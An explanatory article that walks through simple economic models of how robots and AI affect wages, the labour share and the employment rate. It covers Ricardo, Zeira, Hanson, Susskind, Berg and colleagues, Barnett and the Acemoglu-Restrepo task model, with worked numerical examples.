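# Robots, AI and the employment rate: what simple economic models of automation predict and what they assume

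## How a small model links robots to the employment rate

Economic models of automation are short systems of equations that turn an assumed number of robots, or an assumed amount of artificial intelligence, into predictions for output, wages and jobs. In these models, a "robot" is any machine or AI system that does work a person could do. Economists leave out most of the economy so that a reader can trace each prediction back to the assumption behind it. The assumptions largely determine what a model of automation predicts, and economists who start from the same robots predict anything from rising wages to mass joblessness.

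The English economist David Ricardo once believed that labour-saving machinery benefits every class, but he withdrew that view in a chapter added to the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* in 1821. In his example, a capitalist has £20,000, made up of £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 that he spends each year on wages. One year he has half his men build a machine worth £7,500, while the other half produce £7,500 of food and necessaries. His total wealth and his £2,000 profit are unchanged. But after he takes his profit out of the food and necessaries, £5,500 remains for the next year's wages, less than half the previous amount. Ricardo still did not want countries to resist machinery. He expected inventions to arrive gradually and owners to save part of their gains and use the savings to hire workers, so that demand for labour would in time recover.

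The modern approach took shape in the 1990s, when Zeira (1998), in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, modelled inventions that reduce the labour a producer needs but raise the capital. The paper was about the gap between rich and poor countries, but later work on jobs adopted its set-up, in which output comes from many separate tasks and a producer can use either a worker or a machine for each one, once the machine exists. Nakamura and Zeira (2018), in *Automation and Unemployment*, credit Champernowne with the first model of this kind, in 1961. They credit the 1998 version with adding that producers buy machines only where wages are high enough to make them worthwhile, and that workers in the remaining tasks become more productive because they work with more capital. They also fault the 1998 model because workers' share of income drifts to zero in it, while in the data that share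 has stayed somewhere near two-thirds, with a decline in recent decades.

### Employment, unemployment and participation

The employment rate is the share of the adult population that has a job. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics calls it the employment-population ratio and publishes it with two other rates that are easy to confuse with it, all defined in *The Employment Situation* (2026). A monthly household survey sorts people aged 16 or over into three groups. People who did any paid work during the survey week are employed. People without work are unemployed if they are available for a job and have looked for one in the past four weeks (those who expect recall from a layoff need not have looked). Everyone else is outside the labour force, including people who would like a job but have stopped looking.

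| Rate | Calculation | October 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment rate | employed ÷ adult population | 59.3% | 59.3% |
| Participation rate | (employed + unemployed) ÷ adult population | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| Unemployment rate | unemployed ÷ (employed + unemployed) | 4.1% | 4.0% |

The employment rate equals the participation rate multiplied by one minus the unemployment rate. For November that is 0.618 × 0.96, or 0.593. The surveyed population is about 276 million people, so one percentage point of the employment rate is roughly 2.8 million jobs.

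November shows how the unemployment rate can mislead. It fell, but Gould, in *A weakening labor market*, attributes the fall to workers leaving the labour force and notes that the employment rate did not move. The labour force shrank by 178,000, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026). But this is only one month, and the data are noisy. The Bureau of Labor Statistics regards a monthly change in employment in the survey behind these figures as statistically significant only above about 650,000, and Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, doubts that the labour force has begun to shrink.

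When a clerk loses her job to software, the employment rate falls on the day she leaves. If she later stops looking for work, the unemployment rate falls but the employment rate does not change. In October, 6.0 million Americans outside the labour force wanted a job, compared with 7.1 million who were officially unemployed. However, the employment rate does not reflect cuts in hours, and it is low partly because the adult population includes students and pensioners. Among people of prime working age, Berger reports, it was 80.7% in November.

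### From technology to wages and jobs

In these models, technology determines how much output another worker adds, which determines how many workers firms want at each wage. An assumption about labour supply and pay then determines whether weaker demand for workers leads to lower wages or to fewer jobs.

The chain starts with a production function, a formula that gives output Y from the capital K (machines, buildings, software) and the labour L that go into it. del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, trace the approach to Robert Solow's growth model of 1956, which used the Cobb-Douglas form:

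Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

Here A is the level of technology and α is a number between zero and one. The formula has constant returns to scale, which means that doubling both capital and labour doubles output.

The marginal product of labour is the extra output from one more worker when everything else stays the same. If α is one-third and output per worker is $150,000 a year, one more worker adds only $100,000, because she has to share the existing machines with everyone else. Robots can raise output per worker and lower the marginal product at the same time, so an economy can grow richer while employers become less willing to pay for workers.

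In a competitive market, a firm hires until the output added by another worker, the marginal product, equals the wage. The marginal product therefore gives the demand curve for labour. It also determines the labour share, the part of national income that workers receive. In the Cobb-Douglas case this share is always 1−α, here two-thirds, whatever happens to technology or capital. This is convenient, but as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues explain, it cannot account for the fall in the labour share across rich countries since the 1980s.

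Suppose robots make another worker worth 10% less to employers at every level of employment. Restrepo (2023), in *Automation*, a review of the field, writes labour supply as a constant multiplied by the wage raised to some power. That power is the labour-supply elasticity, the percentage change in the employment people choose when the wage changes by 1%. If it is zero, pay falls by 10% and the employment rate stays at 59.3%, which is why models that assume full employment can predict pay cuts but not job losses. If it is 0.5, some people decide that work no longer pays enough. With α at one-third and capital fixed, wages then fall by 8.6% and the employment rate falls to 56.7%.

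The result is far worse if wages cannot fall at all. Employers then cut jobs until the remaining workers are worth their old pay again. Because a 1% cut in the workforce raises the marginal product of the rest by only about a third of a percent, employment has to drop by 27%, and the employment rate ends near 43%. This shows how much of a prediction about jobs can come from the labour-market assumption alone, with the technology unchanged. It is not a forecast, since neither capital nor wages would stay fixed for long.

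### Counting robots as workers

Economists put robots into a production function by converting them into an equivalent number of workers. Restrepo does this separately for each task, defined as a unit of work that either a person or a machine can do. The amount of a task completed equals the number of workers times their productivity, plus the number of machines times theirs. A machine therefore counts as the number of workers needed to match its output. If a welder completes 20 joints an hour and a robot completes 60, the robot counts as three worker-equivalents.

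The conversion applies only to that task, and the same robot may be useless for fitting brakes. It also measures only output. A firm gains from installing the robot only if running it for an hour costs less than employing three welders for an hour. Ricardo had already made this point when he wrote that "Machinery and labour are in constant competition" and that machines often cannot be used until wages rise.

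A 2020 opinion article in The Japan Times uses a cruder model that leaves out tasks. It defines total labour as the number of human workers plus the number of robots, and this sum replaces L in the production function. By this measure, 16 million robots would enlarge the American workforce of about 164 million by a tenth. The robots add to the labour force rather than multiplying what each person can do, as a better tool would. This is a large simplification, because it assumes that a robot is a perfect substitute for a person everywhere in the economy.

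### Combining tasks: the meaning of σ

Once a model has several tasks, it needs a rule for combining them into output. The usual rule is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution formula, CES for short. For two tasks in amounts X₁ and X₂ it reads:

Y = [ a · X₁^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a) · X₂^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here a is the weight of the first task, and the elasticity σ is the percentage change in the relative use of the two tasks when their relative price changes by one percent. Restrepo calls this elasticity λ and combines a continuum of tasks instead of two, but the logic is the same.

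When σ = 0, the tasks combine in fixed proportions. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compare this to a checklist on an assembly line, where extra welding cannot make up for missing brakes. As σ approaches one, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas, and each task keeps a constant share of spending whatever its price. As σ goes to infinity, the tasks become interchangeable and output is their weighted sum. Economists call tasks gross complements when σ is below one and gross substitutes when it is above one.

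In a simple example, a car plant does one unit of welding and one unit of brake-fitting. The two tasks have equal weights, so output is 1 and each task takes half of spending. Robots then raise welding to ten units, while brake-fitting stays at one.

| σ | Output afterwards | Share of spending on brake-fitting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 91% |
| 1 | 3.2 | 50% |
| 2 | 4.3 | 24% |
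| Infinite | 5.5 | 9% |

Spending shifts towards brakes, which have become relatively expensive, if the two tasks are complements, and towards the cheaper welding if they are substitutes. If people still fit the brakes, σ therefore determines whether their share of income grows or shrinks.

### Three meanings of substitution

"Can machines substitute for people?" is really three questions, and an answer to one is often mistaken for an answer to another.

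Restrepo assumes that machines and workers are perfect substitutes on a single task, so a welding robot can fully replace a welder. He concedes that this is a stark assumption, since some machines need people to tend them and some customers would rather deal with a human. σ measures substitution across tasks, and it can be zero even where robots replace welders perfectly. A large empirical literature has tried to estimate a third elasticity, which relates the total capital of a firm or a country to its total labour.

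In Restrepo's model, the capital-labour elasticity equals the elasticity across tasks plus an extra term, because a rise in wages also leads firms to shift borderline tasks to machines. The total can still be below one. The elasticity changes again when firms are added together. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite Houthakker's 1955 result that firms with completely rigid proportions can add up to an economy with an elasticity of one. An estimate for a whole economy is therefore poor evidence on whether an AI system can replace a particular worker. It also does not determine how automation affects the labour share. Restrepo shows that when a firm automates some of its tasks, the share of its income that goes to workers falls, whether its capital-labour elasticity is above or below one.

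### Where the models part

Models disagree mostly about how easily machines can replace workers, how fast capital grows, how much new work appears and how labour markets adjust.

Even economists who use task models differ over σ. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe the standard task model with σ equal to zero. Restrepo treats values below one as the relevant case. Nakamura and Zeira need a value above one, because otherwise producers in their model would not take up every new task.

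Ricardo's bleak example depends on a capital stock that does not grow while the men build the machine. Restrepo takes the opposite extreme and assumes that firms can obtain any amount of new capital at a constant cost. Under that assumption, automation that saves money cannot lower the average wage in a competitive economy, although particular groups of workers can still lose.

New tasks can change the answer as much as capital does. Nakamura and Zeira add a steady flow of new work for people, including building and maintaining the machines, and derive that unemployment due to automation shrinks towards zero. Their proof also requires labour's share of income to stay above some positive level for ever, which they acknowledge is an assumption about the future. Anyone who expects AI to learn the new tasks as well has grounds to reject that assumption, and the conclusion does not follow without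 it.

Many models skip the labour market's adjustment. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that in the baseline task models, displaced workers move straight into other jobs, perhaps at lower pay. Nakamura and Zeira assume that each displaced worker searches for one period and is then certain to find a new job. Both approaches leave out people who look for a year, give up and leave the labour force. These people lower the employment rate but are not counted in the unemployment rate.

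## Robots as extra workers: why wages and employment could fall

The most pessimistic small models of automation treat a robot as one more worker. If people and robots do the same work equally well, a wave of new robots affects pay much as a wave of new people would if they arrived without any tools or buildings. With the Cobb-Douglas formula, the additive model from The Japan Times becomes:

Y = A · K^α · (H + R)^(1−α)

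Here H is the number of people at work, R is the number of robots, measured in worker-equivalents, and K is all other capital, such as factories, roads and ordinary machines.

### More workers, the same factories

The wage equals the marginal product of labour:

w = (1−α) · A · [K / (H + R)]^α

Apart from technology, the wage depends only on how much other capital there is for each worker, human or robot. Suppose α is one-third and K stays fixed. If there are as many robots as people, capital per worker halves, and the wage falls to (1/2)^(1/3), or 79%, of its old level. Output rises to 2^(2/3) times its old level, an increase of 59%.

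| Robots per person | Change in output | Change in wage | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 67% |
| 0.1 | +7% | −3% | 61% |
| 1 | +59% | −21% | 33% |
| 9 | +364% | −54% | 7% |

Suppose a worker earns $100,000 in an economy that produces $150,000 per person. Adding one robot per person raises output to $238,000 per person, which is split equally between the worker, the robot's owner and the owners of the other capital, at about $79,000 each. A worker who also owned a robot would receive $159,000, but one with only their labour to sell would see their income fall from $100,000 to about $79,000.

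If other capital, K, doubles along with the workforce, the wage does not change. The size of the pay cut therefore depends on how much robots expand the workforce relative to the growth in other capital. The calculation also holds the number of people in work fixed, so the whole loss comes through lower pay rather than fewer jobs.

### The cost of a robot as a ceiling on pay

So far the number of robots has come from outside the model. In practice, firms buy a robot only if it costs less than the people it replaces. If an hour of robot work is as good as an hour of human work, then in the long run no firm will pay a person more per hour than it pays for a robot. Leaving out power and repairs, a robot's hourly cost is:

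(interest rate + depreciation rate) × price ÷ hours worked per year

In an invented example, a warehouse worker earns $25 an hour for 2,000 hours a year, or $50,000. A robot that works at the same speed costs $300,000 and loses 15% of its value each year, and the interest rate is 5%. The lost value and interest come to $60,000 a year, more than the worker's pay. But the robot runs for 6,000 hours a year, so each hour costs $10. Once robots are plentiful, the worker can keep the job only at $10 an hour or less. That limit drops to $5 if the robot's price halves. At the original price, a robot half as fast as a person would put the limit at $20.

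Pay across the whole economy would fall to that ceiling only with a great many robots. In the additive model with K fixed, the wage falls from $25 to $10 only when there are 14.6 worker-equivalents of robots for each person. Because each robot works three times as many hours as a person, this is about five robots per worker. They would cost $1.5 million, almost twenty years of a worker's output before the robots were introduced. A single occupation could reach the ceiling much sooner.

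Hoon (2019), in *Growth Effects of Additive and Multiplicative Robots Alongside Conventional Machines*, removes the delay by assuming that owners can instantly convert any existing machine into a robot. They convert machines until machines and robots earn the same return. This leaves fewer machines for more workers, human and robot, so the wage drops immediately. In the model, a robot costs one unit of output and does the work of one person, so the new wage equals the interest rate plus the depreciation rate.

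More saving does not restore the old wage. The interest rate jumps and stays high, so people save more and the economy grows without end. But savers split each new dollar between machines and robots in the same proportion, with two-thirds going into robots if α is one-third, for example. Capital per worker-equivalent therefore stays where it was after the drop, and workers' share of income shrinks towards zero. Restrepo's result that automation cannot lower the average wage does not apply here, because it requires a constant cost of capital, and in Hoon's model that cost rises permanently.

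The weak point is the assumption that capital can be converted into robots overnight, since factory buildings cannot be. Hoon accepts this and argues that investment in buildings and other slow-growing capital would raise wages.

### Machines that help first and compete later

Over the past two centuries machines have spread and wages have risen, which is hard to reconcile with a model in which every robot lowers pay. Hanson (2001), in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, allows for both rising wages and robots that lower pay by including two uses for computers in one model. Ordinary computers help people do their jobs, while intelligent machines do the jobs themselves, and Hanson adds their number to the number of human workers, as in the additive model.

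While computers are expensive, nobody builds intelligent machines. Firms buy a few ordinary computers, which make workers more productive, and wages rise in line with output per person. As hardware gets cheaper, an intelligent machine can eventually earn its cost by doing a person's job. From then on, the cost of the machine sets the wage, and pay falls as fast as computer prices do. If those prices halve every two years, a wage of $100,000 falls to about $3,100 in ten years.

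Economic growth, by contrast, speeds up. Hanson assumes that population grows by 1.5% a year, general technology improves by 1% a year and computer prices halve every two years. The economy then grows by 4.3% a year before intelligent machines become worthwhile and by 45% a year afterwards, because the workforce can expand as fast as factories can make computers. Hanson cited a projection that put a speed-up of this kind at around 2025, but that date has passed without one.

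Wages fall in this model because computer prices fall and there are diminishing returns to scale. A fixed K is not the cause, since all types of capital can grow freely. In Hanson's numerical example, doubling every input raises output by only 71%, as if something else were scarce. With constant returns, the interest rate would have to rise instead, and wages would fall more slowly than computer prices.

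The switch is also too abrupt, because in the simplest version computers become able to do every job at the same moment. Hanson therefore adds a range of jobs, ordered from those in which people have a small advantage over computers to those in which they have a large one. Computers take over the jobs in that order, but the change can still be quick. Suppose people's advantage is three times as large in the job three-quarters of the way along the range as in the job one-quarter of the way along. If output per person grows by 22% a year, computers can go from doing a quarter of all job types to doing three-quarters in four years. Wages can keep rising in this version only if people's advantage in the last remaining jobs has no upper limit.

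*A Model of Technological Unemployment* (Susskind, 2017) focuses on those remaining jobs. Susskind accepts the common reply to pessimists that when machines take over some tasks, the tasks they cannot do become more valuable, but he doubts that people will be the ones doing them. Economists had named driving, taking restaurant orders and identifying a bird from a glimpse as tasks that software could not readily do, but in each case a product that did at least part of the task appeared within about two years.

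In Susskind's model, making any good takes two tasks. "Traditional" capital always does one of them. Either a person or "advanced" capital does the other, and people have a larger advantage in more complex goods. Better traditional capital raises the value of human work, but better advanced capital pushes people into a shrinking set of complex goods. If the second task accounts for half of all spending and machines do it for 80% of goods, workers receive half of the spending on the remaining 20%, or 10% of total income.

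Their pay also falls in absolute terms, because the robot-cost ceiling applies to one task after another. At the border between goods made by people and goods made by machines, a firm pays the same for either. Machines become more productive without limit while the return on owning them settles at a constant level, so the cost of using a machine for any task tends to zero, and so does the wage.

Two of Susskind's assumptions are strong. The first is that savers can build only advanced capital, while the traditional capital that helps workers stays fixed. The second is that machines keep improving forever at every task, including the most complex. If people instead keep a lasting lead in some tasks, the wage need not fall to zero.

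### Lower pay, lower saving

Workers lose in all of these models, but the economy grows richer. *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* (Sachs and Kotlikoff, 2012) describes a worse possibility, in which better machines harm nearly every later generation. People in the model live for two periods. When young, they are unskilled and compete with machines. They invest a fixed share of their wage in machines and in their own skills, both of which provide income when they are old. Each generation of young workers therefore depends on capital that the previous generation saved out of its wages.

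When machines improve, the old gain because they own the machines and the skills. The young earn less and save less, so the next generation starts with fewer machines and fewer skilled colleagues. That generation earns and saves even less, and the decline continues until the economy settles at a lower level. In the paper's example, machines suddenly become ten times as productive, the wage of the young drops from 5.10 to 2.53 units of output, and only the generation already old at the time gains.

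The wage of the young falls only if machines can replace unskilled workers easily enough. The elasticity of substitution between machines and unskilled workers must exceed a threshold, which is the elasticity between their joint product and skilled labour, divided by skilled labour's share of income. If that second elasticity is one and skilled workers receive half of all income, the threshold is two. Sachs and Kotlikoff's example treats machines and unskilled workers as perfect substitutes, so the wage must fall.

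As evidence that the shift from young to old is under way, Sachs and Kotlikoff compare American men aged 45 to 54 with men aged 25 to 34. The older group's median income was 4% higher in 1950 and 41% higher in 2011. This is weak support, because the gap narrowed slightly among women after 1970, and they suggest that the decline of factory work hit young men harder.

*Robots Are Us* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2015) models software instead of robots. Programmers write code, and firms combine it with capital to make goods. Old code can remain useful, so today's programmers compete with code written by their predecessors. The paper simulates a rise from zero to 70% in the share of code that stays useful into the next period.

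At first, wages rise by 7.6% and national income peaks at 7.8% above its starting point. But people put much of their savings into the rights to existing code instead of machines and buildings. After six periods, the economy has over 50% more code and 65% less capital. National income ends 4.2% below where it began and wages end 24.8% below, while the labour share falls from 75% to 57.5%. Each period lasts 30 to 40 years, so the decline takes about two centuries.

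The result depends on how much people save. In the main simulation, young workers save 20% of their income. When Benzell and colleagues raise this to 85%, national income ends 16.8% higher and later generations are better off, although wages still fall by 2.2%. The economy also wouldn't shrink if parents cared about their descendants as much as about themselves, because scarce capital would raise interest rates and families would save more. Benzell and colleagues consider the evidence against families behaving this way very strong.

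Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015), in *Robots*, also found that in some versions of a related model, small improvements in robots harm later generations while large ones help them.

The weakest assumption is that young workers do all the saving. Many American workers spend everything they earn, so a cut in their pay would reduce consumption much more than investment.

### How long a recovery could take

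Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2018), in *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?*, make that objection and build a model around it. Workers spend all of their pay, while capitalists save and choose between investing in robots and in other capital, such as factories. Robots compete with workers, but they also make factories more profitable because there are more workers, human or robot, to use them. Over time, capitalists therefore build more factories, which raises the demand for human workers too.

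In the benchmark version, robots can do any job but are not perfect substitutes for people. Berg and colleagues compare the wage in the long run with and without growth in other capital:

| Elasticity between robots and workers | Improvement in robots | Wage if other capital is fixed | Wage if other capital grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 200% | −11% | +24% |
| 5 | 50% | −9% | +8% |
| 10 | 30% | −11% | +12% |

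So whether the long-run effect is positive or negative depends on the assumption about capital. But the long run takes many years to arrive. In the first case in the table, capitalists begin by moving money out of factories and into robots. The stock of other capital shrinks by 4% in five years and regains its old level only in year 14. The wage doesn't recover until year 20. Even then, workers fall behind in relative terms, and the labour share drops from 61% to 44%.

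In a second version of their model, Berg and colleagues let displaced workers move freely into tasks that robots cannot do, because they expected optimists to object that robots cannot do everything. This does not shorten the time the wage takes to recover. With an elasticity of 2.5, the wage falls by as much as 5.3% and stays below its starting point for 27 years. With an elasticity of 5, it falls by as much as 20.6% and stays below its starting point for 38 years.

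### How close a substitute a robot has to be

The additive model assumes perfect substitution, which is an extreme case. Berg and colleagues derive how close a substitute a robot must be before better robots lower the wage at all. With other capital fixed, the wage falls only if:

elasticity between robots and workers > elasticity between other capital and work ÷ other capital's share of income

"Work" here means the combined work of people and robots. In the Cobb-Douglas case, the elasticity on the right is one, so with a capital share of one-third the threshold is three. If the elasticity of substitution between robots and people is below three, better robots raise pay from the start, even without new factories.

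Estimates of the elasticity between other capital and work run from 0.4 to 1.2, which puts the threshold between about 1 and 3.6. Nobody has estimated the elasticity between robots and workers directly, but Berg and colleagues calibrated it to data on information technology up to 2013 and obtained 2.13. Because this value lies within the threshold's range, we cannot tell from past data even the direction of the first effect. Future AI may well be a closer substitute for workers than the office computers of 1990 were, which would make the pessimistic prediction more likely.

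Above the threshold, closer substitution makes the fall in pay deeper and longer but the eventual gain larger. With an elasticity of 20, a 20% improvement in robots keeps the wage below its starting level for more than 280 years. With perfect substitution, the wage never recovers. Robots and factories grow together forever, as in Hoon's model, and the wage ends 13.4% lower in the simulation. In both cases, the wage stays below its starting level for longer than a worker's lifetime.

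Wages can be much higher when robots are good but imperfect substitutes for workers. The forum essay *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* points out that pay can be high even when machines can run the economy alone and workers receive only a small share of income. Suppose an economy has only H people and R robots. If they are perfect substitutes and one worker produces one unit, the wage is one unit however many robots there are. If the elasticity of substitution is two instead, output can be written as (√H + √R)², and the wage is 1 + √(R/H). With 100 robots per person, the wage is 11 units, although workers receive only 9% of income. The wage is higher in this second case because a person still adds something that one more robot would not, even though robots could do all the work in either case.

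### AI workers that multiply faster than other capital

In Berg and colleagues' model, wages recover because factory building catches up with the growth in robots. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, doubts that factory building would keep up with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as technology that can replace people in every kind of work. AI workers are software, so their number can grow as fast as the supply of hardware. Barnett notes that the world's computing capacity doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would take a huge amount of planning and slow permitting.

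Suppose that AI workers double every two years and other capital grows by 5% a year. In the additive model, once AI workers make up most of the workforce, the wage falls by about 9% a year. To offset this, general technology would have to improve by about 10% a year, far faster than it ever has. But AI could also speed up research and construction. Despite his much gloomier title, Barnett finds it plausible that wages will hold steady or rise for many years after AGI is in wide use.

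His long-run argument concerns things that no investment can produce, such as land. He adds land, W, to the formula:

Y = A · L^a · K^b · W^c, with a + b + c = 1

If labour (L, both human and artificial) and capital (K) double while land stays the same, output less than doubles and the wage falls. Before the Industrial Revolution, population growth repeatedly pushed wages down to subsistence in this way. Technology has since improved fast enough to outweigh this effect, but Barnett argues that it cannot improve for ever. At 1% a year, productivity would rise by a factor of about 10^129 in 30,000 years, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, the wage falls towards the cost of running an AI worker, which could be well below the cost of feeding a person.

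If land's share c is 10%, a thousandfold increase in both labour and capital cuts the wage only by half, and doubling A would make up for it. But the Cobb-Douglas form keeps land's share at 10% however scarce land becomes. If nothing can replace land or energy, their share of income rises as the economy grows, and the wage falls much faster. Barnett's conclusion therefore depends on both an end to technical progress and a scarce input that is hard to replace.

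He guesses there is a one-in-three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years and a two-in-three chance within 100. These are his personal judgements and do not come from the equations.

Barnett also responds to the argument from trade theory that, by the principle of comparative advantage, people would still have useful work even if AI were better at everything, because AI workers would specialise where their lead is greatest. Barnett accepts this, but replies that the principle doesn't guarantee any minimum level of pay. There may always be a job for a person who will work for almost nothing. If the employment rate collapsed, it would be because the available jobs paid too little to be worth taking. People could still live well on dividends, state support or charity.

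### More than one kind of worker

All workers are alike in the additive model, so it doesn't show the largest losses, which fall on low-skilled workers. In a third version of their model, Berg and colleagues let robots replace only low-skilled workers, while skilled workers become more productive. Skilled pay rises by 56% to 157% in the long run. Low-skilled pay falls by 26% to 56%, and low-skilled workers' share of national income drops from 31% to between 8% and 18%. Growth in other capital no longer reverses the fall in their pay, which tends to be larger in the long run than in the short run.

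Some robots make people more productive instead of competing with them. Hoon calls these "multiplicative" robots and gives the example of software that medical staff use to search huge databases. Total labour is then (1 + R) · H instead of H + R. With one person, one robot and a fixed K, output rises by 59% in both models, so data on output alone could not distinguish them. But the marginal product of a person rises by 59% in the multiplicative model, whereas it falls by 21% in the additive one.

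When Hoon puts both types of robot into one economy, pay in non-routine jobs grows steadily. In routine jobs, a fall in capital per worker lowers pay, while more productive colleagues in non-routine jobs can raise it. This second effect helps routine workers only if routine work was relatively abundant before the robots came and routine and non-routine work are gross substitutes. Even then, their pay rises overall only if the second effect outweighs the first.

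## Machines take over tasks: job losses, cost savings and new work

In the additive model, a robot competes with every worker in the economy, but real machines usually take over one task at a time. A welding robot, for example, replaces people at welding but not in the rest of the car plant. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo built what is now the standard model of automation on this observation. In their model, described in *Artificial Intelligence, Automation and Work* (2018), automation hurts workers by taking tasks away from them and helps them by making production cheaper. Demand for labour can rise or fall, depending on which effect is larger.

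### The threshold between machines and people

Imagine all the tasks in the economy arranged along a line from 0 to 1. At the start are the tasks at which machines do best compared with people, such as stamping metal. At the far end are those at which people have the greatest advantage. Acemoglu (2024), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, gives people a productivity γ_L(z) at task z and machines a productivity γ_K(z). If an hour of work costs w and an hour of machine time costs R, a firm gives the task to a person only when:

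w / γ_L(z) < R / γ_K(z)

The left side is the cost of one unit of the task by hand, and the right side is the cost by machine. Because people's advantage grows along the line, the two costs cross only once, at a threshold called I. Machines do every task up to I, and people do the rest.

In a hypothetical warehouse, a worker costs $30 an hour and a machine $12. Each can sort 60 parcels an hour, so sorting costs 50 cents a parcel by hand and 20 cents by machine. A worker can pack 20 fragile items an hour but a machine only 5, so packing costs $1.50 an item by hand and $2.40 by machine. The firm therefore buys machines for sorting and keeps its packers. The threshold is the task at which a worker is 2.5 times as productive as a machine, because a worker's hour costs 2.5 times as much.

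A change in prices moves the threshold. If the wage drops to $24, people take back the tasks at which they are between 2 and 2.5 times as productive as machines. If machine time drops to $10 an hour instead, machines take over tasks up to the point where people are three times as productive. An invention can also move the threshold by letting machines do something they could not do at all before.

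These causes differ in how much money they save. At the threshold, a person and a machine cost the same, so a firm saves almost nothing when a small price change leads it to switch a borderline task to a machine. A new invention can save much more, because the machine may be far cheaper than a person from the start.

The model leaves out the tools that people use in their own tasks. Acemoglu admits this is clearly unrealistic, but reports very similar results when workers have tools too.

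### From the threshold to the wage bill

The calculation is easiest when σ equals one, so that each task keeps a constant share of spending. If all tasks have equal weight, people's tasks receive a share 1−I of all spending, and since nothing but labour goes into them, all of that money is pay:

wage bill = (1−I) · Y

The wage bill is average pay multiplied by the number of people at work. When the threshold moves, it changes for two reasons:

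% change in wage bill ≈ % change in (1−I) + % change in Y

The first term, the displacement effect, is negative whenever machines take over more tasks. The second, the productivity effect, is positive because cheaper production allows more output. Other values of σ change the size of both effects.

If new machines raise I from 40% to 44%, people's share of tasks falls from 60% to 56%, so labour loses 6.7% of its tasks. The newly automated tasks account for 4% of spending. If each becomes 30% cheaper, the economy saves 4% × 30% = 1.2%, and output rises by about that much. The wage bill falls by about 5.5%, since 0.56/0.60 × 1.012 = 94.5% of its old level. A saving of 30% is realistic for industrial robots, since Acemoglu cites expert reports that they save about 30% of labour costs.

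If everyone keeps a job, average pay falls by 5.5%. If pay cannot fall, firms cut jobs instead, which lowers output. With capital fixed, employment then has to fall by about 12%, which would take the American employment rate from 59.3% to about 52%.

The capital stock would soon grow, however. Owners of capital now receive 44% of a slightly larger output instead of 40%, so their income rises by 11% and they have a reason to build more machines. If they build until the return on a machine falls back to its original level, the capital stock grows by about a fifth, and the wage bill ends about 2% above its starting point instead of 5.5% below.

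Acemoglu proves that wages must rise in this case. All income goes either to workers or to the owners of capital. If an invention raises the output from a given number of workers and machines, and the return on each machine cannot change, the whole gain must go to workers. Restrepo's result about capital at a constant cost uses the same reasoning. But Acemoglu points to recent work in which the return on capital tends to rise after automation, so average pay could fall even in the long run.

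Whatever happens to capital, the labour share in this example drops from 60% to 56%.

### So-so automation

If the machines that take over those tasks save only 5%, labour still loses 6.7% of its tasks, but output rises by just 0.2%, and with capital fixed the wage bill falls by 6.5%. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so" automation, because the machine can replace the worker but saves little money. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks at work*, expect it where people were already fairly productive at the task, or where the machine does it only moderately well.

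For the wage bill to hold steady without any new capital, output would have to rise by 7.1%. The cost of each newly automated task would have to fall by about 82%, meaning a machine would have to do the work for less than a fifth of what a person costs. The 82% figure comes from the exact logarithmic formula because simple multiplication is too rough for savings this large.

So for a given number of lost tasks, workers do better when the machines are excellent than when they are mediocre. In the additive model with fixed capital, workers do worse as robots improve, because better robots are equivalent to more competitors. The task model also gives a reason why heavy spending on automation can coincide with slow productivity growth.

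Even when capital is freely available and the average wage rises, workers whose tasks are automated can end up worse off. Acemoglu and colleagues show that if automation affects only one group and the cost savings are small enough, that group's pay must fall. Other workers can be affected too. Displaced welders, for example, become cheaper to hire and take borderline tasks from other workers, which puts pressure on those workers' pay.

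Some technology raises output without displacing anybody. Firms can improve machines in tasks that machines already do, which Acemoglu calls the deepening of automation. His examples are IT security, inventory control and automated quality control. In the example above, a 10% cut in the cost of the 40% of tasks that machines already did would raise both output and the wage bill by about 4%. Acemoglu thinks AI is less likely to work this way. It may do more to help people with tasks they keep, for instance by giving them better information. With σ equal to one, this help also raises the wage bill in line with output, but with σ below one, workers gain less.

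### New tasks and the balanced path

Cheaper production, more capital and better machines can all raise pay after a wave of automation. But Acemoglu and Restrepo consider these incomplete remedies because output per worker still rises more than wages, which lowers labour's share of income. People need new work for that share to recover.

New tasks are work that did not exist before and in which people have an advantage over machines. Acemoglu and colleagues mention radiology, which grew out of advances in radiography, and ride-hailing and delivery jobs, which depend on smartphones and satellite positioning. A better tool lets workers produce more of the same thing, which lowers its price. New tasks instead spread workers' hours over a wider range of work, so the gains do not diminish in the same way.

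After machines' share of tasks rises to 44%, people do 56 of every 100 tasks. Bringing the human share back to 60% takes ten new human tasks for every 100 existing ones, rather than four, because each new task also adds to the total: (56 + 10) / (100 + 10) = 60%. If new tasks keep arriving at this pace, automation can continue forever while the labour share stays constant and wages rise with output. Economists call this a balanced growth path.

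Nakamura and Zeira reached a similar result by assuming a steady flow of new work. In *The Race between man and machine*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) explain why that flow might speed up in response to automation. Firms develop both automation and new uses for labour for profit. Automation raises productivity more than it raises wages, so labour becomes cheap relative to what it produces, and inventions that use labour become more profitable.

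Suppose a research team can automate a job that costs $100 by hand and $70 by machine, for a gain of $30. Or it can develop a new service worth $100 to customers, which people can provide for $80, for a gain of $20. The team chooses automation. After many teams have done the same, wages are 10% lower, while machines cost as much as before. Automating such a job now gains only $20, because the work costs $90 by hand. The new service now costs $72 to provide and gains $28, so the team switches to inventing work for people, which raises demand for labour again.

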